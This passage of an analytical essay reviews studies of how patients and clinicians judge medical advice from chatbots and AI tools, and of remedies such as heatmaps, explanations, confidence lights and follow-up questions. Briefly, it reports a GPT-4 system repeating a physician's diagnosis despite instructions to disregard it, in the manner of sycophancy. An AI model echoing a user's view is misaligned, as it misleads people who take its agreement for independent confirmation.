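Bean and colleagues conclude on their website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with a chatbot. The results support this only for naming a condition. Chatbot users did no worse than the control group at deciding where to go for care, which matters more to someone with a dangerous headache.

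### Where the right answer got lost

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition appeared in about 95% of the answers the models gave alone, 69% of the conversations and at most 34.5% of the users' final answers. The rate was therefore about 26 percentage points lower in conversations than when the models answered alone, and it fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer. Even when the model had mentioned a relevant condition, users left it out of their final answer at least about half the time.

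The scoring exaggerates both losses to some extent. An answer received credit if any condition in it matched, with no deduction for wrong ones, so longer lists were more likely to score. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and users named an average of 1.33. A user who dropped one of two suggestions would sometimes drop the right one, even after considering both carefully.

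The share of conditions that were correct can be compared regardless of how long each list is. The doctors' lists included 34.0% of the conditions the models mentioned in conversation and 38.7% of those users gave in their final answers. If users had picked at random from the conditions the models mentioned, the share would have stayed at about 34%. The margins of error do not overlap, so users probably did filter out some incorrect conditions, but this raised the share by less than five percentage points.

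Multiplying these averages gives about 0.75 correct and 1.46 wrong suggestions per conversation, and about 0.51 correct and 0.82 wrong conditions per final answer. If every condition in the answers came from the conversations, users kept about two-thirds of the correct suggestions and a little over half of the wrong ones. Using the paper's separate counts of relevant conditions per answer, which are mostly lower than 0.51, would shrink or erase even this difference.

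The models' 34.0% may also understate the quality of their advice. The researchers counted suggestions by having GPT-4o extract every condition a model mentioned, which could include conditions the model brought up only to rule out. Users could leave those out of their final answers without any medical judgement, so they may have filtered the real suggestions even less than the figures indicate.

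Participants had some idea of how well they were doing, since they rated their confidence in their choice of care higher, on average, when the choice was right. But a person can know they are unsure without knowing which part of the advice to reject.

### Thirty conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One user with the symptoms of gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about. Several users mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to raise anything else.

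The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, they focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. A British user could probably spot that last error, but would need some medical knowledge to notice that a model had added wrong diagnoses to a correct one.

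In the case of the student with the headache, who has bleeding around the brain, two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second user had written that the headache came on suddenly, which is the typical sign of such a bleed, so there was a reason for the different advice, although Bean and colleagues present it as an extreme case of inconsistency. The first user couldn't have known how much this detail mattered, but GPT-4o could have asked about it. A severe headache with a stiff neck also needs urgent attention even without a sudden onset.

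Some users did catch errors. In a conversation about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, and the user steered it to the right conclusion. Another user seems to have held back some information on purpose and used it later to test the conditions the model suggested. That is a better check than the one used by two participants who treated the chatbot much like a person when explaining their choices. One of them said it "seemed pretty confident". Thirty transcripts are too few to show how often users do any of these things.

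The researchers also replaced the human participants with an LLM that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, well above the human results. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people's choices varied. The simulated patients' scores for naming conditions were unrelated to the human scores. Exam questions were no better at predicting human results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

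### Invented patients and models from 2024

Bean and colleagues paid people who weren't ill £2.25 each to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. A person in real pain may try harder and can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether pressing on the spot makes it worse. But fear can make people describe their symptoms badly, and real patients don't start with a clear written summary. It is therefore hard to predict whether real patients would do better or worse than the participants. All ten scenarios also described common conditions, so participants may have recognised some of them without help.

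The models are also out of date, since the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, and their accuracy may drop less in conversation if they ask users for missing details, as the models in the replication of the ChatGPT Health test sometimes did. Better knowledge would help less when users read the right condition and then leave it out of their answers. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks will carry over to real users.

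Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, or with real patients. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a newer product, but the researchers wrote every message themselves, so the study did not test whether users would forget a symptom or ignore the advice.

### When users only have to read the answer

Researchers can study how people use a tool's advice separately from how well they describe symptoms by entering the case for them. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, with 600 lay people in Germany in March 2024. Each participant read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. Participants then saw a results screen with advice from either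 ChatGPT or Ada, assigned at random, and chose again. Ada was one of the more accurate symptom checkers in earlier tests.

With Ada, the share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, it went from 54.8% to 54.2%. The trial had no group that reconsidered without advice. However, the ChatGPT group also reconsidered and did not improve, so reconsidering is unlikely to explain Ada's effect.

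In an earlier test, Ada had solved 19 of these 27 cases, so people who always accepted its advice would have scored about 70%. The participants closed about two-thirds of the gap between their starting score and that figure. Like the dermatology physicians who used CORA, they would have scored higher overall by following the tool every time than by using their own judgement.

It is less clear why ChatGPT made no difference. Its advice may have been no more accurate than the participants' own decisions, or they may have failed to find a clear recommendation in it. The researchers also interviewed 24 people, mostly from their own circles, who thought aloud while using one of the two tools. Some complained of generic replies or felt overwhelmed by information, which fits the second explanation. Trial participants didn't have to describe any symptoms, so incomplete messages like those Bean and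 colleagues found can't explain the result.

In the interviews, lay people accepted a recommendation when it fitted what they already knew or had experienced. They trusted a tool more when the advice seemed personal, or when using it felt like talking to someone, though neither impression is good evidence that the advice is right. When a recommendation contradicted their own view, they tended to choose a doctor's visit, which settles the question safely but adds to over-triage.

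In everyday use, researchers can see whether people intend to follow advice on urgency, but seldom whether the advice was right. Kopka and colleagues cite a study of real users in which symptom checkers seemed to make people regard their problem as less urgent, but the researchers could not check the cases to see whether that was justified. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared how well users' plans matched the recommended care in two versions of a triage tool made by Infermedica, which employs members of the team. A user who planned to follow a wrong recommendation also counted as a match. One version uses a fixed questionnaire and the other an LLM conversation, but both use the same statistical engine for the reasoning. Keeping the engine constant helps to isolate the effect of the conversation, although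 the users were not randomised.

### Twelve minutes of searching

Before chatbots, the main worry was that people would search the web and come away with a frightening misdiagnosis. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) tested this with 5,000 American adults in April 2019. Each read one of 48 short vignettes, imagined that a close relative had the problem, and gave up to three diagnoses and a level of urgency. They then searched the internet for as long as they liked, 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

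The share of people who listed the right diagnosis rose from 49.8% before the search to 54.0% after it. Triage didn't improve. When the researchers grouped the answers into "today" and "later", 74.5% were right before the search and 74.1% after it. Anxiety and confidence stayed the same. About 85% of people kept their original diagnosis and 87% their original decision on urgency.

After the search, 24% of people whose first decision on urgency was wrong changed it (311 of about 1,275), compared with 9% of those whose first decision was right (329 of about 3,725). People were therefore nearly three times as likely to abandon a wrong decision as a right one, but many more had been right at first, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

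Searching online improved diagnosis by about four points, which doesn't obviously explain why Bean and colleagues' control group did so much better than the chatbot users. Search engines may have improved by 2024. The control group may also have relied more on their own ideas about the illness, and the chatbot users may have put theirs aside.

### Rating answers as accurate or inaccurate

Other researchers have asked lay people directly whether an answer is right. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran three experiments with about 100 people each in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025). They took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the GPT-3 answers, and the researchers sorted 56% of them into a high-accuracy group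 and the rest into a low-accuracy group.

When participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, they were right about half the time, no better than chance. They were as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. In the next experiment, 96 people rated answers without knowing the source.

| | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
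| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical care (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The study's most worrying result is that participants judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, only eight percentage points fewer than the high-accuracy ones. This suggests that they could hardly tell the two apart. The evidence that they trusted AI over doctors is weaker. The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers, but not significantly. Participants also found the doctors' forum replies harder to understand, and some of those replies contained obvious typing errors. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* nevertheless describes an MIT study, apparently this one, as finding that patients often trust AI over clinicians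 even when the AI is demonstrably wrong. The participants in this study were online volunteers, not patients.

The label "low accuracy" is also a problem. Each physician answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether an answer was accurate. Three "maybe" votes and one "yes" were enough to put an answer in the low group, so the group could include answers that no physician had called wrong. The physicians also appear to have known that an AI had written the answers. In a further test, physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers as less accurate than the doctors', while ratings from six others who didn't know the source showed no significant difference. Some of the answers that lay readers failed to reject may therefore have been acceptable.

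A newer survey found more favourable results. In August 2025, Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, a rash, headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Genspark, an AI service, had written ten accurate replies and five deliberately inaccurate ones. On average, about 75% of participants agreed that an accurate reply was accurate, and 23% said the same of an inaccurate one. This gap of more than 50 percentage points is far larger than the eight-point gap in the GPT-3 experiment.

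Several features of the survey made the errors easier to catch. Everyone saw three replies to each problem in a fixed order, and the wrong advice on chest pain came straight after correct advice on the same problem. An AI told to write something inaccurate may also make a cruder mistake than one that occurs naturally. GPT-3's errors came from ordinary attempts to answer real questions, so they are probably closer to what users meet, even though the model is very old. Denecke and Gabarron decided which of the survey's replies were accurate without asking a clinician.

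The average also hides large differences between the five wrong replies.

| Inaccurate reply about | Called accurate | Neutral | Called inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 36% | 23% | 42% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Rash | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| Child with high fever | 17% | 11% | 71% |
| Heartburn | 11% | 12% | 77% |

More than half of the participants failed to reject the wrong advice about chest pain and headache, two problems where delay can be dangerous. They did best on heartburn, which many people have had. Trust in the replies was not significantly associated with age, earlier use of chatbots for medical advice, or participants' rating of their own ability to understand health information. KFF's poll measured people's confidence that they can tell true health information from false, and the result for self-rated ability is a reason not to rely on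 that confidence.

Lay people and experts can disagree about most of a tool's answers. The 2026 review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarises a test by Zada and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4.0 received incomplete questions like those of people trying to diagnose themselves. Experts and non-experts both judged 31% of its 94 answers correct, but the two groups agreed on only 34% of the answers.

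People's beliefs about the source of advice can also affect their trust. In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, participants rated GPT-3's high-accuracy answers as more trustworthy when they were labelled as a doctor's. The label made no significant difference to trust in the low-accuracy answers. Only about a third of the 100 participants saw each label, so this pattern may not be real. If it is, participants noticed something about the quality of the answers.

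### Acting on the advice

Ratings and imagined decisions don't show how often people act on a chatbot's advice, though some clearly do. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice, including on health. The TAIGHA paper mentions a ChatGPT user who followed advice on cutting down on salt and was hospitalised with bromism, or bromide poisoning. A single case shows that such harm is possible, but not how often it happens.

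Clinicians often don't hear about the advice. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, a survey from July 2026, 90 of 115 patients and relatives (78%) had not discussed AI-generated information with a health professional. Some may have ignored the information, and others may have seen a doctor without mentioning it, so the survey doesn't show how many acted on it alone. Of the 23 who had raised the subject, 14 described the professional as supportive and nine as sceptical. About 62% of respondents were at least moderately concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated information, and only 6% considered it more trustworthy than traditional sources. People with rare diseases tend to know their illness well, so these figures may not apply to someone with a new symptom.

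People who compare an AI's opinion with a doctor's seem to give the doctor's more weight. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, published in August 2026, reports that disagreements between the two were uncommon and rarely led participants to favour the AI. Most asked for clarification, reinterpreted the AI's answer after hearing the doctor's explanation, or went to another doctor. Joe Riley, who refused leukaemia treatment because of an AI's advice, would be an exception.

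When the AI and the doctor agreed, participants often took this as independent confirmation of the diagnosis. But if the patient had already told the chatbot what the doctor said, it may only have repeated the doctor's diagnosis, as LLMs did in the experiments on sycophancy. The study also only covers people who had a doctor's opinion to compare with the AI's, so it can't show what people do when a chatbot persuades them that they don't need a doctor.

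## What helps users catch errors

Developers and hospitals can try to help users reject wrong advice by changing what the tool shows, when it shows it or how they train users. Such a change improves judgement only if it increases rejection of wrong advice more than rejection of right advice. Suppose a warning raised the RSR of the dermatology physicians who used CORA from 65% to 80% and lowered their RAIR from 64% to 49%. They would keep more of their right answers and correct fewer of their wrong ones. The two rates would still add up to 129%, so the physicians would be more likely to stick with their own answers but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

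### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Users who can see the reason for a diagnosis should be able to reject the diagnosis when the reason is absurd. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this idea in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). The image-reading models they used are now outdated, but the experiment remains one of the largest on the subject.

The Hospitalist describes a study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two vignettes came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

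Some of the models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had trained others to be systematically biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

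Clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements without AI. The table shows by how many percentage points their accuracy changed when they saw a prediction.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps did not make clinicians distrust the good models or protect them from the biased ones. With a biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps still lost nine points. They did 2.2 points better than those who saw none, but the difference was not significant. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

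Because the two unaided vignettes always came first, tiredness or practice may have affected the changes from baseline. Neither can explain why the heatmaps made so little difference, since both groups followed the same order.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the heatmaps were obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was malfunctioning. She told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A doctor who sees colour over the ribs may look for a rib abnormality, although the colour is evidence of a fault in the model.

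A user who understands an explanation may still learn little about the model. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that many explanations come from a simpler model that approximates the original. If the simpler model matched the original exactly, the original would need no explaining. They would prefer that experts test a system's predictions against real outcomes.

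### Reasons written by an LLM

An LLM can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, which a doctor can check against the case more easily than a coloured highlight on an image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for LLM advice in a randomised experiment. Each of 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without an LLM, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of the three formats.

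| Format of the advice | Average length | Advice right | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points (95% CI −1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 209 words | 13 of 20 first, 16 of 20 in the list | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

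Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the LLM's errors, but the formats also differed in how often the advice was right. Radiologists who copied every answer given with step-by-step reasoning would have scored five points higher than those who copied every answer in the short format, and 15 points higher than those who copied the first entry in each list. The actual differences were 7.2 and 9.7 points, so more accurate advice could explain much of the benefit. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and expertise, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the other two formats was no longer statistically significant.

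In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it, and signs of cancer in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. The step-by-step answer gave the correct diagnosis, melanoma of the eye. The list began with metastatic carcinoma and did not include melanoma. The radiologists who saw the list were therefore judging a different diagnosis as well as a different explanation. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a tester would have to keep the diagnosis the same and change only the reasons.

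*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that users were more likely to follow incorrect advice when it came in the list format. In Khanna and colleagues' study, medical students also did worse when wrong advice came with an explanation. LLM explanations can evidently inform users, but they can also persuade them to accept wrong advice.

Explanations may help users catch errors if they refer to details of the case. Outside medicine, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. For part of each game, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with reasons and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. But players also trusted explanations for superficial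 features such as quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

### A traffic light beside the advice

A warning can show users which advice to check, so they don't have to work it out from the reasons given for the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. The same Lahore group had earlier tested 44 physicians with flawed ChatGPT-4o recommendations. In the new study, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six vignettes and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations.

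Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, orange or green light. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

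In the group's earlier trial, errors in half of the recommendations lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. If the trials are comparable, the cues recovered about half of that loss, although the newer trial used a different model.

According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the colour of the light depended on the average of three ratings of confidence in the recommendation, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models were 100% confident. With a benchmark accuracy of 90%, for example, ratings of 95, 95 and 70 would average 87 and give a red light, while three ratings of 95 would give an orange one. GPT-5.1 also produced the recommendations, so only two of the ratings came from other models.

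Every physician in the treatment group had both cues, so the trial can't show which one was responsible for the effect. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can lower trust in all the advice or prompt more checking, but only the light can hint at which recommendation is wrong. A trial with four groups (neither cue, the figure alone, the light alone, and both) would separate the effects.

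The abstract also gives a single difference for all six vignettes. Physicians may have gained about 15 points on the three with errors and stayed the same on the others. Or they may have gained 20 points on the wrong recommendations and lost five on the right ones, because the cues made them wary of all the recommendations. In a clinic where one recommendation in ten is wrong, the first pattern would raise average scores by about 1.5 points, and the second would lower them by about 2.5. Physicians may also have gained on the right recommendations, because an orange or green light encouraged them to accept good advice.

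### When the light is wrong

A light can be wrong by turning red beside a correct recommendation or by staying orange or green beside a wrong one. Suppose it turns red for 75% of wrong recommendations and 20% of correct ones. The table shows what physicians would see across 1,000 recommendations.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Red lights on wrong advice | Red lights on right advice | Red lights that are justified |
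|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | 375 | 100 | 79% |
| 10% | 75 | 180 | 29% |

If the tool were more accurate, a much larger share of the same light's warnings would be false alarms. Physicians who saw mostly false alarms might start to ignore the light, and those who kept acting on its warnings would reject a lot of correct advice.

Missed errors may also be more common in practice than in the trial. The researchers inserted the trial's errors deliberately, and the three LLMs may detect inserted errors more easily than the kind LLMs tend to make themselves. If all three models miss an aortic dissection, they may give high ratings to a list that omits it. According to the registration, standard AI safety warnings stayed on the screen even with a green light, but a general warning doesn't show the physician which green lights are wrong.

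In Gor and colleagues' quiz, teams failed to adopt a correct AI suggestion 64.5% of the time when one of their two AI teammates agreed with their wrong answer. A second opinion that repeats a mistake can make it harder to correct, and a green light on a wrong answer could falsely reassure users in the same way.

Displaying the tool's own confidence is simpler than asking other models to rate its advice, but the confidence score is often uninformative. When the humans and an AI disagreed in the quiz, using the AI's stated confidence to decide which to believe worked little better than chance. The display also helps only if users act on it, and the less experienced pathologists in the larynx study sometimes didn't.

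### Who should answer first

Recording a diagnosis before opening the tool gives doctors something to compare the advice with and might stop them from adopting the tool's first idea. It could also make them defend a bad guess. Seeing the advice first may broaden the diagnoses they consider, but it could also narrow their attention to the tool's suggestions.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 American physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. The physicians had an hour for up to six vignettes, the same ones Goh and colleagues had used. They worked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case independently, compare its views with the doctor's, criticise each diagnosis and invite discussion.

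| | Physician first, then AI | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43 | 27 |
| Completed cases | 146 | 108 |
| Average final score | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |
| AI output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses (29 cases sampled per group) | 48% | 3% |

Physicians who assessed cases before consulting the AI averaged 75% on their own, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between physicians who consulted the AI first and those who consulted it second was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16).

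The AI-first group gives a better estimate of the tool's benefit because its physicians answered each case only once. They scored 9.9 points higher than the other group did on its first, unaided answers, and a second look at the cases cannot explain that gap. Some of it could come from less careful first answers by physicians who knew they would get another chance.

Physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial hardly benefited from ordinary ChatGPT on these vignettes, although the AI alone scored about as well as it did in Everett and colleagues' trial. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the better result. Their participants pasted the case into a system with prepared instructions, so they saw a good answer without having to write a good prompt. That supports the view that poor prompting held back the earlier group. But the new participants were also more used to these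 tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

The trial did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so it cannot show whether physicians are better protected against wrong advice when they consult the AI before or after giving their own answer. In the group that answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician consulted the AI and fell in 12. Physicians may have followed bad advice in some of those 12 cases and changed their minds for other reasons in others.

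The last row of the table shows a drawback of answering before consulting the AI. These physicians pasted their own answers in with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. Doctors can avoid this by leaving their own diagnosis out of the prompt at first.

Huang and colleagues tested two ways of using PULSE, their LLM for hormonal and metabolic disease. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 cases alone and then reviewed PULSE's answers. Three other junior specialists and three residents saw the answers alongside the cases from the start.

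| | Own diagnosis first (5 specialists) | PULSE alongside (3 specialists) | PULSE alongside (3 residents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis first, range across physicians | 48–56% | 45–60% | 49–62% |
| Correlation with PULSE's performance, range | 0.72–0.88 | 0.29–0.60 | 0.39–0.75 |

The correlation measures how closely the cases a physician got right matched those PULSE got right. Unexpectedly, the physicians who committed to a diagnosis first correlated more strongly with PULSE. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first diagnoses. Reviewing PULSE's answer as a separate step may have focused their attention on it, whereas the others could treat it as one source among several. But each column contains only a few physicians, and different people worked in each order, so their habits could also explain the difference.

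Neither study establishes that answering first makes doctors better at rejecting wrong advice. Answering first does leave a record of what the doctor thought without the tool, which a hospital could use to check whether the advice makes its doctors' diagnoses more or less accurate.

### Pauses and arguments on both sides

Software could make doctors pause before accepting its advice by hiding the "accept" button for half a minute or asking them to name a finding that does not fit the suggested diagnosis. The pause is meant to interrupt automatic agreement but does not teach them anything new, so it can help only doctors who already know the warning sign they are overlooking.

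None of the trials by Everett, Qazi, Spitzer or their colleagues imposed a pause, so they provide no estimate of its effect. Huang and colleagues recorded how long physicians took without PULSE, but these figures are suggestive at best. On average, the senior specialist spent 446 seconds per case, the junior specialists 378 and the residents 254. Both groups of specialists spent longer on harder cases, while the trend among residents was too weak to be significant. Residents might benefit from slowing down on hard cases, but they may have stopped early because they had no more ideas.

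The time a pause takes is easier to estimate. Pausing for 30 seconds for each of 20 patients takes ten minutes a day, mostly spent on advice that was right. A hospital could reduce this by requiring a pause only when the doctor and the tool disagree, or when acting on the advice could be dangerous. Pausing only for disagreements would miss cases where both made the same mistake.

Another way to slow doctors down is to show the evidence for and against each diagnosis. In the dissection case, the evidence against a heart attack should include the blood pressure readings, which a heart attack does not readily explain. Everett and colleagues' system produced criticisms like this, but both groups had access to them, so the trial cannot show how much they helped. The system also failed to display the joint analysis in 10% of cases in the group that answered first.

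Spitzer and colleagues' list format came close to testing such arguments separately, and it brought no clear gain. The arguments can also mislead, as they did in the case of the woman with the eye melanoma. GPT-4 gave sensible reasons against lymphoma, sarcoma and the other alternatives, which made metastatic carcinoma look stronger, but the correct diagnosis was not on the list. Asking which findings the leading diagnosis doesn't explain might work better, because a doctor can answer that question even when the list is incomplete.

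### Practice with errors and feedback

General instruction in AI has limits. Physicians in the Lahore group's earlier trial did worse with flawed advice despite a 20-hour course. Practicing with the tool's actual mistakes would be more specific training. A trainee would diagnose a case, decide whether to accept the tool's advice, and then learn the right answer and what should have revealed any error. The cases should also include correct advice that looks doubtful, or trainees may learn that rejecting the tool is always right.

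Medical schools have begun to try parts of this. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that gave second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and an exercise using a chatbot. To show that such practice improves judgement, a trial would need to give trained and untrained students new cases with both right and wrong advice. Testing them again some months later would show whether the skill lasts.

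In the quiz tournaments, the share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds. Players could see whether their AI teammates had been right, and they chose new teammates before each round. They may have learned to judge the answers or to pick better teammates, or the later questions may have been easier. The tournaments had no comparison group that played without feedback, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

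Feedback can also fail when it arrives one patient at a time. In a study by Vinas and colleagues, physicians still believed the AI's meaningless labels after learning the results of 60 patients. A hospital would probably do better to show its doctors pooled results, such as how often the tool was right about chest pain last year, along with the cases it missed.

### Tools that decline to answer

Users have fewer errors to catch if a tool gives no answer when it is likely to be wrong, but the tool must be able to identify those cases. The invented LLM from the calibration example, which gave 100 diagnoses at each of three confidence levels, illustrates this.

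| Policy | Answers shown | Right | Wrong | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 300 | 182 (61%) | 118 | 0 |
| Withholds answers with 50% confidence | 200 | 132 (66%) | 68 | 50 |
| Answers only with 90% confidence | 100 | 70 (70%) | 30 | 112 |

The strictest policy withholds 112 right answers and 88 wrong ones, and 30% of the answers users still see are wrong. Users might also trust those answers more because they know the tool withholds uncertain ones. A trial should therefore check whether users become less careful with the answers they see and how well they manage the cases where the tool gives none.

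A more ambitious design takes the doctor's abilities into account. According to Everett and colleagues, Wilder and colleagues (2020) trained a system for finding breast cancer in lymph nodes to focus on the cases where pathologists are weakest and to learn when to defer to them. To do the same, a general-purpose LLM would need comparable data on where its users make mistakes.

Users can also silence an AI themselves. The quiz teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering certain questions on its own, and eight of the nine earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active. But the teams learned quickly and publicly when an AI was wrong, whereas doctors often do not.

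A refusal to answer is also useful only if the user knows what to do next. OpenEvidence declined to choose an urgency level in some of the mild cases described earlier. A doctor can carry on without an answer, but a patient at home may assume that no answer means nothing is wrong.

### What might help patients

Helping patients may require improving the advice or making their decisions safer, instead of relying on their judgement. Follow-up questions improve the advice. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o told a user with a terrible headache to lie down. Asking "Did it start suddenly?" might have changed that advice.

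Neither Bean and colleagues nor Kopka and colleagues varied whether the tool asked questions, so their trials do not measure how much questions help. A direct test would randomise users to two versions of the same LLM, one of which had to ask about a symptom's onset, location and severity before giving advice. Researchers would record both the quality of the advice and what users decided to do. Users might get better advice without becoming better at judging it, because well-chosen questions could also make wrong advice seem personal and so more trustworthy.

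A plain statement of uncertainty might read, "I can't tell from this whether the pain is coming from your heart, and a doctor would need to do an ECG." The patient learns from this what is missing and who can supply it. Like the benchmark figure in the Lahore trial, a disclaimer that appears under every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes", gives patients no reason to doubt one answer more than another. To be useful, a statement of uncertainty has to appear mainly when the tool is likely to be wrong, but the confidence levels given by current LLMs are often high whether or not the answer is likely to be right.

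Doctors commonly end a consultation by telling the patient which changes should bring them back. A tool can do the same with advice that applies whatever else it has said, such as "If the pain is sudden and tearing, or you feel faint, call an ambulance." Patients then only have to recognise the sign, without working out whether a diagnosis of muscle strain is right. This makes such advice the most promising of the three remedies for people without medical knowledge.

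The benefit depends on how many dangerous cases the warning signs pick out. Suppose a tool wrongly reassures six of 1,000 people with chest pain, and the advice sends four of those six to hospital along with 50 people who didn't need to go. The tester then has to weigh the four corrected errors against the 50 unnecessary visits. The warning should also come first, where people will see it, and use words that patients use. Someone who has never had a "tearing" pain may not know whether theirs counts. Neither of the two lay trials tested such a warning separately from the rest of the advice.

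### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on correct advice | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians | Accuracy fell 9.1 points with them, 11.3 without; no significant protection | Accuracy rose 4.4 points with them, 2.9 without | One more image to inspect |
| Step-by-step LLM reasoning | Spitzer and colleagues, 101 radiologists | Overall gain of 12.2 points over no LLM, partly because the advice was better | Included in the same overall gain | About 190 words to read |
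| Benchmark figure and traffic light | Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians | Overall gain of 7.6 points, with half the advice wrong | Included in the same overall gain | A brief look, plus three model ratings per case |
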